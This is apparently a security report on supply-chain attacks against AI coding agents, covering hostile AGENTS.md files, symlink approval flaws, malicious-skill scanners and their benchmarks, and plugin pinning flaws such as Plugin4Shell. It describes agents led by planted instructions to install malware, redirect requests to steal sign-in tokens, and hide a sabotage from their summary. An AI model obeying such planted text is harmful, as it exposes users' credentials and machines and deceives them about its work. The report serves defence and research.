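Only Claude Code had started to resolve symbolic links before asking for approval, and it did so only in some cases. Its new version names the real file when a copy would change the user's machine-wide Claude settings. If the target is the project's own list of MCP servers, it warns about a sensitive file but still shows the link's path. If the target is an SSH key outside the project, the only sign of the real target is in the wording of a second option that most people would not choose.

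Adversa AI considers the change a fix in practice, even though the report was rejected. It published no success rates, so the work shows that the attack is possible in all six agents but not how often it succeeds in each.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* (Callahan, July 2026) reports variations of the link problem in six assistants. The worst case was Amazon Q, which wrote to the file before offering an Undo button, even though its model had identified the link in its reasoning. Amazon has fixed this as CVE-2026-12958. *GhostApproval* reports that five of the six vendors fixed or acknowledged the problem, and that Anthropic disputed it despite having already shipped a patch. "Acknowledged" may mean only that a vendor accepted the report, so this does not establish that five products now show the real target.

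Automated build machines are more exposed than laptops. They often trust their working folder and approve tool calls automatically because nobody is there to answer prompts. Adversa AI says a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project) could then set off the whole chain without a click. The instruction file alone may be enough on these machines. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex in its non-interactive mode followed hostile instructions from the project before turning to the user's request.

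### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The agent was running in the customer's Downloads folder, not a repository, and was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file there.

Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers assume a browser saved it from a website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Websites can save a file to that folder without a click, and operating systems do not treat a text file as a program that needs approval. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* mentions a demonstration page that saved a harmless file this way.

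The malicious instruction file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It asked the agent to add a server called "project tools" to its settings and install the package. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that the change went into Codex's machine-wide configuration, so sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server. Deleting the file from Downloads would not undo the change.

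*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the researchers reproduced the attack with the customer's file. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task they gave it. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The file's length, 13 kilobytes, also seems to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install a package.

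For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to save a new address for the agent's requests. The file presented this address as the company's internal gateway. CVE-2026-21852 involves the same setting, but here the agent writes it after the user has trusted the folder. Claude Code made the change about half the time, which let the researchers capture the user's sign-in token and take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code in the same session through a helper agent that connected to their server.

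The two rates measure different things. One counts runs of an installed program and the other counts a saved setting. The researchers also used their own file in the Claude test. They did say that Claude was much harder to fool. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts for either test. Claude Code normally asks a person before it makes such a change, so it is unclear what role approval played in the successful runs.

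Running a coding agent in the Downloads folder exposes people to this attack, and the habit seems to be common. About half of Forever's customers do it at least occasionally, and Clubic reports that more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions were started there. Forever's customers are companies that bought software to monitor their agents, so they may not be typical.

### Whether a trusted folder settles the matter

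Most vendors hold that trusting a folder is the user's decision and that what follows is not a flaw in the product. Anthropic's bug bounty programme told Adversa AI that accepting the trust prompt makes the user responsible for the folder's contents. In Google's view, SymJack victims attack themselves, since they clone the project and approve the command. Forever's researchers reached the same conclusion about the Downloads case, where the agent followed an instruction file as intended, and wrote that "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch".

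A good argument for this position is that developers run a project's code whenever they build it, run its tests or install its dependencies. Someone who does any of these things in a malicious project has probably been compromised already, with or without an agent. For *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's researchers built a malicious package that wrote an AGENTS.md file telling Codex to slow down the finished program and leave this out of its summary. OpenAI replied with similar reasoning that a compromised package is dangerous even without the instruction file.

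Critics answer that the trust prompt gives people too little information to make a decision. Adversa AI reported in May 2026 that Claude Code's newer prompt no longer mentions MCP servers, and that four agents started a project's servers as soon as the user accepted. (Its later SymJack report says that Cursor's command-line agent does ask about each project's servers, so the count may be three.) Gal Weizman, one of the Forever researchers, makes a more basic complaint in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). He says an agent is useless in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits ‘Trust’".

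He was talking about a different finding, in which Forever showed that one click on a link in a malicious project could let a page in the built-in browser of Claude Desktop or VS Code read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the user had trusted the project, though Anthropic accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Weizman's two positions are compatible because the attack breaks a limit that is supposed to confine local pages in both browsers to their project folder, while nothing limits the requests an instruction file may contain.

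The critics argue that no project file should be able to start a program or change machine-wide settings without separate approval. Adversa AI wants agents to ignore project settings that switch on MCP servers. It cites a precedent in Claude Code, which already prevents projects from switching off permission prompts. Codex requires separate approval for hooks. Datadog's test suggests that OpenAI could extend this review to MCP servers, which also run commands from the project at startup.

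The vendors' argument is much stronger for code that runs inside the project while the developer works on it than for lasting changes elsewhere. Trusting the Downloads folder does not seem to include agreeing to a new server in every other project. An agent could ask for approval in plain words whenever anything, including the agent itself, tries to change its machine-wide configuration. Such changes are rare enough that these requests should add little to developers' existing approval fatigue.

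Separate approvals would still leave gaps, because a project can run code through settings that look harmless, and nobody can list them all. Datadog's trick with the search path is one example. Datadog therefore advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no valuable credentials. Forever advises them not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any instruction file they did not write before an agent does.

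## Scanning tools before they are installed

Few developers will read every file of every add-on before their agent does, so marketplaces and security companies run scanners to check them. Researchers have tested these scanners mostly on skills, which are hard to check because they mix program code with instructions to a model. A skill can be malicious without containing any dangerous code, and the installation step of a legitimate skill can look like an attack.

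### What each kind of scanner inspects

Pattern scanners search code and text for suspicious constructions, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. They are fast and give the same answer every time. But they can flag the many legitimate skills that download files, and an attacker who knows the rules can evade them by rewording the text. Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner for MCP tool descriptions missed more than half of the attacks.

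Signature scanners compare files with records of known malware. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, passes each file to about seventy antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. Signature scanning works well against a program that somebody has already reported, but much less well against a sentence that tells an agent to copy the user's email to a stranger.

Language-model reviewers read the instructions and scripts together and check whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. They can flag a calculator that opens a network connection it doesn't need. But they cost more to run, and an attacker can try to inject instructions into the reviewer.

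Attention methods detect injected instructions by examining a model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text as it processes a new one. An injected instruction tends to draw attention away from the user's request. Attention Tracker, a detector built on this idea, relies on the assumption that instructions come from the user and everything else is plain data. That assumption fails for a skill, which consists entirely of instructions.

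The remaining method is to run the skill in an isolated test environment and record what it does. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent tries out a skill's harmless functions. The system blocks and records any attempt to read real credentials or send data out. The agent's statement that it refused to steal something is weak evidence unless the skill's files contain the instruction to steal.

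They then measured what each kind of evidence added, using the same language model as judge throughout. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The judge scored 0.70 with the skill's text alone, 0.85 after adding the record of the test run, and 0.89 after also adding pattern findings. On 140 test skills, the complete system caught 68 of 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's open-source skill scanner, with a small language model attached, also caught 68 but flagged 40 of the harmless ones. The two systems differ in several ways, so the test does not show which difference explains the gap in false alarms.

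Test runs also remain more reliable than file scans when attackers adapt. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a method that identifies where a skill could do damage, then creates tasks and files to trigger the harmful behaviour, such as a fake login file for a skill that organises folders. In one experiment, an attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills to escape detection. Scanners that only read the files mostly failed after one or two rounds, while the audit caught at least 19 of the skills in every round.

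Different scanners seldom flag the same skills. ClawHub, the public skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, uses three scanners: VirusTotal, a pattern scanner, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA product that combines patterns with a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one, and all three flagged only 468.

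Much of this disagreement comes from what the scanners look for. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, largely because it warns about broad powers even in honest skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, see the disagreement as a reason to combine scanners. It could also mean that many of the alarms are wrong, but their data cannot settle this because another language model gave the final verdict on each skill.

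### Twelve scanner set-ups on the same skills

Measuring how often scanners are right requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Real attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills, and another 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model that had its refusals removed, using real malicious packages and prompt injections as patterns and real skills as disguise. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behaviour and hiding place.

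A generated skill entered the set only after a test at run time:

1. A coding agent called OpenCode loaded the skill in a container and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.
2. Monitoring software recorded the files, processes and network connections of everything the agent started.
3. A program searched the record for the expected effects, such as a connection to a particular address.
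4. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the record or the agent's answer and judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred.

A skill passed if either check confirmed at least one expected behaviour. If neither did, the generator received an explanation of the failure and tried again, a few times at most. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for skills with malicious code and 75.8% for those that relied on instructions alone. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label.

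The labels are more reliable for malicious code than for malicious instructions. Malicious code leaves traces in the system record, but an instruction often leaves only the agent's reply, which the language model must interpret. The researchers also counted a skill as a "verified" attack if the agent recognised the injected instruction and refused it, so some of the verified instruction attacks did no harm in the test.

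They ran ten scanners in twelve setups, testing Sentry's and Cisco's with and without a language model. In the table, recall is the share of the 3,944 malicious skills that a scanner flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 4,000 benign skills that it flagged.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
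| Cisco Skill Scanner (with model) | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Patterns | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 82 | 2.05% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | Patterns | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
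| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Patterns | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Patterns | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Patterns | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

No scanner combined high recall with few false alarms. The best three all used a language model, and each flagged at least 15% of the benign skills. Guo and colleagues think this is because the same action can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another. For example, whether installing a helper program is harmless depends on whether the skill's task calls for it.

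Most scanners caught malicious code more often than malicious instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code and 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. It did worst on skills that make the agent slip biased or false content into its answers, catching 35.8%. In Guo and colleagues' results, Sentry's full scanner still caught 97.6% of prompt injection attacks, although they write in their abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on such attacks.

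Two features of the design may favour particular scanners. GPT-5.4-mini helped decide which generated skills entered the set, and it also powered AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's reviewer, which gave those two an advantage on any attack the model recognises easily. The benign skills were ClawHub's most downloaded, and all had passed the marketplace's own screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it is unsurprising that VirusTotal raised only four false alarms among them.

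The researchers also tried eleven tools made for related problems. Those designed to detect malicious packages or prompt injection either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged most of the benign ones. Attention Tracker flagged all 7,944 skills. Combining one tool from each group did not help. Accepting an alarm from either tool flagged too many benign skills, and requiring both to agree missed most attacks.

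### Why the order changes on real attacks

The scanners rank very differently on the 703 wild skills alone. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, moving it from ninth of the twelve scanners to near the top, and Snyk's rose from 28.7% to 77.2%. AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues describe the two rankings as almost opposite, which is fair for the middle of the table but not the top. Cisco's scanner with a language model came first on the wild skills at 98.2%, and the counts for individual behaviours imply that Sentry's full scanner caught at least 92%.

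The skills found in the wild are much alike. Two accounts published 569 of them (81%), and 609 deliver malware, nearly always by telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609, but once antivirus engines recognise the files of one campaign, each further copy counts as another detection. VirusTotal caught only 3 of the 33 wild skills that steal credentials and 3 of the 18 that steal other data.

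VirusTotal had probably also seen many of these skills before. VirusTotal (2026) reported analysing 314 skills from one ClawHub publisher, all or nearly all of them used to deliver malware, and Guo and colleagues began their collection from such public reports. The generated skills were new to every engine. Outside the wild set, VirusTotal detected only about 7% of malicious skills and Snyk about 18%, based on the published totals.

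The results on skills found in the wild suggest how well a scanner stops more copies of a known campaign, while the results on generated skills are a better guide to how well it stops new attacks. Much of the wild set comes from two accounts, so its 703 skills provide much less evidence than 703 separate attacks would.

### Using attention to find the suspicious passage

A language model that reads a long skill can miss a single malicious line in pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) uses attention to choose which passages to examine closely.

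One detector first splits a skill at its natural breaks, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reads the whole text, and the detector adds up the attention the model gives each passage. The five passages with the most attention go to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rates how likely each is to contain a malicious instruction. If the highest rating passes a fixed threshold, the detector flags the skill.

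The method assumes that an instruction that attracts little attention would not influence an agent. This may not hold exactly, because the agent that loads the skill runs a different and much larger model than the one used to measure attention. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills among 141, the injected passage was among the five that attracted the most attention 86% of the time. The full detector caught 11 of the 21 and raised no false alarms, so most of its misses came from the second model, which read the right passage and judged it harmless.

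#### What it found in three marketplaces

The researchers then collected 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. They ran their detector on all of them and, for comparison, had DeepSeek read every skill in full. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the complete text of 359 flagged skills.

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, with the purpose hidden | 82 |
| Malicious, with the purpose in plain view | 49 |
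| Tools for attack or security testing | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 83%, or 131 malicious skills out of the 158 that reviewers classed as either malicious or false alarms. This figure excludes the security tools and the 121 disputed skills, which made up a third of all the skills reviewed. If none of the disputed skills were malicious, the share across all 359 reviewed skills would be 36%. The size of the disputed group shows that it is hard to judge whether a skill is malicious, even for people who can read its whole text.

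The 82 hidden skills matter most, since a user could install one by mistake. Of these, 35 steal credentials and 34 install malware. One is described as a tool that prepares a project for release, but it collects every file likely to hold a secret and uploads them to a location labeled as shared team storage. In another, a stock-analysis skill, one line of configuration sends all requests through the attacker's server, where the attacker can read and alter them.

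The detector caught 68 of the hidden skills, while the same DeepSeek model caught 37 when it read each skill in full. These counts exclude skills that both methods missed. The full reading did slightly better on openly malicious skills, and it also caught some installers whose commands the splitting step had not separated from the surrounding text. In a smaller comparison, SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner caught 13 and 10 of 65 malicious skills, but the researchers' own methods had flagged all the skills in that sample, which put the other scanners at a disadvantage.

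Sending text to DeepSeek cost about $34 for the whole scan, against $76 for reading everything. Etteib and colleagues call the saving an order of magnitude, but by their own count the detector sent the model 2.8 times less text. Both sums are trivial for a marketplace, so the better results on hidden skills are a stronger reason to use the method than the lower price. Reviewing 359 skills by hand probably cost far more than either scan.

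### How many alarms are real

Malicious skills are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a marketplace holds 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. That is roughly the rate Liu and colleagues found when they confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If Snyk's scanner performs as it did in MalSkillBench:

- It catches 28.7% of the 160 malicious skills, about 46.
- It wrongly flags 2.05% of the 99,840 harmless skills, about 2,047.
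- Of its 2,093 alarms, 46 are real, or about 2%.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same calculation for three scanners gives:

| Scanner | Real alarms | False alarms | Malicious skills missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | 2,047 | 114 | 2.2% |
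| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 125 | 26% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 157 | about 23,400 | 3 | 0.7% |

The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Even if Snyk's scanner caught all 160 malicious skills, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. VirusTotal's share is higher despite its lower recall, because it very rarely flags a harmless skill.

Both inputs are assumptions. The prevalence comes from two registries in January 2026 and is probably too low. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, about twice that prevalence. At ClawHub's rate, the share of Snyk's alarms that are real would roughly double but still be under 5%.

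The example also depends on a bigger assumption, that benchmark rates carry over to a marketplace. VirusTotal's false-positive rate is based on four false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.26%, or from 27 to 256 false alarms in the example. The rate on real listings may be higher still. Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal had flagged as suspicious or malicious 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub's final review called clean. If those were all false alarms, the example would have about 4,400 of them instead of 100, and fewer than 1% of VirusTotal's alarms would be real. However, a language model did the final review, and it may have cleared some skills that VirusTotal was right to flag.

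Results for Cisco's scanner without a language model vary even more. Truong-Le and colleagues measured a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 55%, Guo and colleagues measured 35.6% and 9.6%, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, measured 2.5% and 1.1%. Some of the gap comes from settings, since Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file and counted only its serious findings. The studies also tested different sets of skills.

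Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers to detect malicious skills and tested them on skills from both familiar and unfamiliar collections. The best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same mix of collections as the training skills, and 62.4% when they came from collections it had never seen. It had apparently learned each collection's style along with the signs of an attack. A marketplace can therefore only learn its own false-alarm rate by measuring it on its own listings.

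### What a scan before installation cannot see

A scanner can check only the material it receives. A scan of the skills that recommended react-codeshift could have detected that the package did not exist, but not what an attacker might later publish under that name. The same limit applies whenever a skill has the agent read a web page or use a remote MCP server.

A scan result also applies only to the exact files scanned. It does not cover an update that later adds credential theft, as happened on skills.sh, or a copy swapped in during distribution, as in the October attack on Cursor's marketplace.

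Some malicious behaviour waits for a condition, such as a date, a codeword or a particular file. Running the skill in a test environment reveals this behaviour only if the condition occurs during the test. Tests lasted one minute in Liu and colleagues' study and at most six minutes in MalSkillBench. Reading the code can reveal the condition, if the code is available. Truong-Le and colleagues note that the testing agent chooses what to try, so two runs of the same skill can produce different evidence. They warn that one clean run does not show that a skill is harmless.

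Most scanners also check one skill at a time. Etteib and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own detector, since a harmless-looking skill can contain instructions to install a second, malicious one. The GhostSplice attack on MCP exploits a similar gap.

### What marketplaces scan, and how far to rely on it

The two best-documented marketplaces now scan skills automatically. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal scans everything published on ClawHub, partly with Code Insight, a feature that uses AI to describe what a skill's code does. TechInformed reports that ClawHub approves a skill if Code Insight rates it benign, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks downloads if it looks malicious. ClawHub also said it would rescan all active skills every day. Rescanning can catch a malicious update to a hosted skill, but not new content on an attacker's server.

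Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills listed on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search results, and its installer shows the audit results before installation. Someone who follows a direct link to a flagged skill sees a warning but can apparently still install it. Snyk says its scan starts when somebody installs a new skill with the site's installer. Vetting elsewhere is patchy, and some registries, such as skills.rest, did none when Liu and colleagues studied them.

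These checks miss some malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 on ClawHub, probably after the VirusTotal scans had begun. They found none among 2,512 skills from skills.sh, but that sample is too small to show that the site has none.

Automatic blocking makes sense for precise scanners such as VirusTotal because they can remove many copies of a known campaign with little effect on honest publishers. More sensitive scanners are better suited to choosing which skills a person should review. A strict threshold keeps the number of reviews manageable, and the attention-based study found 131 malicious skills among 134,934 by reviewing a few hundred.

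Scanning can also show what a skill can do, regardless of its author's intent. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run shell commands and 13% could reach credentials. Skill authors can list the tools their skill uses, but only 770 of the skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list only turns off approval prompts for the tools it names and does not restrict the use of others. A developer who learns that a text-formatting skill can reach credentials has a good reason to avoid it, even if no scanner flags it as malicious.

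The value of a clean result to a developer depends on the scanner. With the rates from the worked example, a pass from Snyk's scanner lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to about 0.12%, which offers little reassurance. A pass from Sentry's full scanner lowers it to about 1 in 30,000, if the scanner's recall on new attacks matches its benchmark recall. That scanner also rejects almost a quarter of harmless skills, which is too many for a marketplace that has to treat publishers fairly but matters less to a developer who can choose another skill for the same job.

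## Controlling which tools and versions are installed

A clean scan protects a developer only if the machine then loads the same files that the scanner read. Several controls help ensure this by limiting which tools an agent can install, which versions it accepts and where the files come from. Each control blocks a different step of an attack, and another may cover the gaps it leaves.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
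|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Unknown add-ons and look-alikes | A malicious update to an approved add-on, unless the list also fixes the version |
| Private registry | Direct downloads from public sources | A bad version that somebody copied in |
| Lock file or hash pin | Silent changes to a chosen version | A version that was already malicious when the developer pinned it |
| Waiting period | Attacks that someone notices within days | Attacks that stay quiet for longer |
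| Blocked install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program loads or starts the package |
| Signed provenance | Files published from outside the project's build system | Malicious code that goes through the build system |

These controls have to work automatically because agents install too many packages for people to check by hand. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), Bloom Security, which monitors agents on its customers' machines, found that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' dependencies. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 29 hours a month per developer.

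### Approved lists and private registries

An approved list names the add-ons that an organisation's developers may install. The list belongs in managed settings, which an administrator places on each machine and which override user and project settings. If a project could edit the list, a malicious project could approve its own add-ons, as older versions of Claude Code allowed with MCP servers.

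The main products offer some control over which tools are installed. According to InformatiqueNews' *Codex s'ouvre aux plugins et vise frontalement Claude Code*, administrators can mark each Codex plugin as installed by default, available or forbidden. Claude Code's managed settings can restrict the marketplaces and MCP servers that developers add, and VS Code has a similar policy for extensions. Administrators also need to check what each product includes by default. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) notes that one public marketplace, Awesome Copilot, is available by default in all three products.

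A private registry goes further, because the organisation hosts the files itself. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes a registry that stores each plugin release as a signed file that nobody can change. The registry also records which machines downloaded each version, so a security team can find affected machines after an attack. JFrog sells this registry, and its security scanning for plugins was still "coming soon" at the time of the announcement.

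Claude Code can use JFrog's registry directly as a marketplace, but for Cursor and Codex, a separate JFrog program downloads and verifies each plugin and copies it into the right folder. Cursor's own team marketplace accepted only plugins stored on GitHub. JFrog's program does not by itself stop a developer from installing plugins from elsewhere, so Cursor and Codex still need an approved list.

Somebody has to maintain the list of approved tools, test new versions and answer requests. If that takes too long, developers will probably bypass the list, which is easy when a skill is only a folder of text. JFrog mentions developers copying Cursor commands from Slack messages, and a rule restricting marketplaces does not cover a file that someone pastes in.

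### Pinning a version

Pinning fixes a component to one exact version. Developers usually pin packages with a lock file, where the package manager records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and normally a hash of each file. On later installations, the package manager compares each download with the recorded hash and stops if they differ.

The hash matters because a version label can point to different files over time. In Git, a branch moves with every change, and a project's maintainers can move a tag, the label that usually marks a release. A commit hash is calculated from the contents and history of one snapshot, so changing a file produces a different hash.

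It is less clear whether plugins can be pinned. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that Claude Code's marketplace offered no pinning by hash, and advised maintainers to publish from protected tags instead. The security company AIR Security, however, describes marketplaces that pin every plugin to a reviewed commit. Both accounts may be right if pinning is optional for whoever runs the marketplace, in which case a developer cannot assume that a plugin is pinned.

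### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR published a flaw in how four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, handled pinned plugins. A safe installation takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the pinned commit hash from the marketplace's catalogue.
2. It asks Git to fetch the plugin's repository and switch to that commit.
3. It checks which commit Git actually switched to, and stops if this differs from the pin.
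4. It installs the files.

All four agents skipped the third step. Git can interpret a name differently than the agent intended, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the agent reported that it had successfully installed the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line that compares the installed files with the pin and aborts if they do not match.

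AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because of automatic updates, which Claude Code and Codex run by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that the agents repeated the faulty procedure whenever the marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit. A developer who had installed a reviewed plugin months earlier could therefore receive unreviewed code without doing anything. The attacker still needed to control the plugin's repository, as its author or by taking it over, which AIR says had already happened to 925 skills.

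AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Position on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub says its platform blocks the misleading names on which the attack depends. AIR agrees, but points out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which do not block such names. GitHub's rule therefore protects only Copilot users whose plugins are all hosted on GitHub. An organisation could reduce the risk by approving only plugins hosted there, though a check inside Copilot would be more reliable.

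Google tells Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security says Antigravity does not have the pinning system that the attack exploits. Moving therefore avoids this flaw, but if Antigravity has no equivalent system, users also lose the protection that a working pin would give them.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and said its customers were not affected, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but the patches from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also says no marketplace can solve the problem alone, because the missing check belongs in the agent. An approved list of plugins should therefore come with a minimum agent version.

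### What the plugin standard leaves out

Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard that GitHub's products have supported since August 2026, defines a shared layout for skills and MCP server settings so that one plugin can work in several agents. It does not require the check that the four agents skipped, though a common standard could.

The version rules in the Agent Plugins standard concern the format. Each plugin must declare which version of the standard it follows, and the agent must interpret the plugin using rules it already has, without downloading any while loading it. The project leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each product. According to Forkast, it has also deferred signature verification until after the first release. Upstash, which has published a plugin in the new format, notes in *Agent Plugins Explained* that the standard does not address whether to trust a publisher.

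An organisation with three agents may therefore need three sets of approval rules for the same plugin. The plugin may also behave differently in each agent, because the standard lets each product add its own parts, such as hooks, in separate folders. A reviewer who checks only the shared part could miss a command that one agent runs automatically.

### Waiting for others to find the malware

Attackers who take over a legitimate package often have only a few hours before someone notices. On 9 September 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious release of dforge-mcp, an MCP server distributed through npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, citing the security company CloudSEK, reports that the release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. A rule that rejected releases less than a day old would have blocked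 it, the malicious Nx packages and the tampered Claude Code extension.

Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default proposed dependency updates only when a release is at least three days old, according to GitHub. An agent can still install the newest version itself, so the package manager or private registry needs its own minimum-age rule. The package managers pnpm, Yarn and Bun have offered this setting since 2025.

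A waiting period only delays an attack unless someone else finds the problem before the period ends. Detection does not depend entirely on victims, because automatic scanners download new npm packages on the day they are released. npm has also started to scan some releases before publishing them. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that maintainers who hold a release for approval can now approve it only after a malware scan.

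The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is the delay to security fixes, which matters more because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. The usual solution is to install verified patches sooner. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, and it bases them on published advisories about known flaws, so an attacker cannot skip the wait just by calling a release urgent.

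Organisations that set their own waiting period need a similar exception and a person to approve it. That person should confirm the advisory independently of the new release, since an attacker who controls a package can also write its release notes. The agent should not make this decision, because it may treat those notes as instructions.

### Blocking install scripts

Most of the npm worms have started from an install script. GitHub announced in June 2026 that version 12 of npm would turn off install scripts by default and let developers approve the ones they need. The package managers pnpm and Bun already run install scripts only for dependencies on a trusted list.

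Even with scripts disabled, a dependency fetched from a Git repository instead of the registry could run code during installation, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (February 2026). npm added a setting to refuse Git dependencies but left it off by default so that existing projects would keep working.

In May, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) explains that the packages included a Git dependency, which pointed to code on GitHub that ran the malware during installation. Refusing Git dependencies would probably have stopped this version of the attack. npm 12 will refuse them by default, along with dependencies fetched from web addresses.

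Defaults matter more when agents install software, because they normally use whatever settings they find. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options.

Some popular packages fail until someone approves their install scripts. An agent trying to finish a task might approve them itself, so the approvals are safer in a file that the agent cannot edit.

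Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the dforge-mcp attack, because the malicious code ran when the MCP server started. Anyone who installed the release without starting the server was unharmed, but coding agents normally start MCP servers at the beginning of a session.

### What signed provenance proves

Provenance is a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. npm creates one automatically when a project uses trusted publishing, which GitHub made available to all users in 2025 (*npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*). With trusted publishing, the project's build system proves its identity to npm with a token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal.

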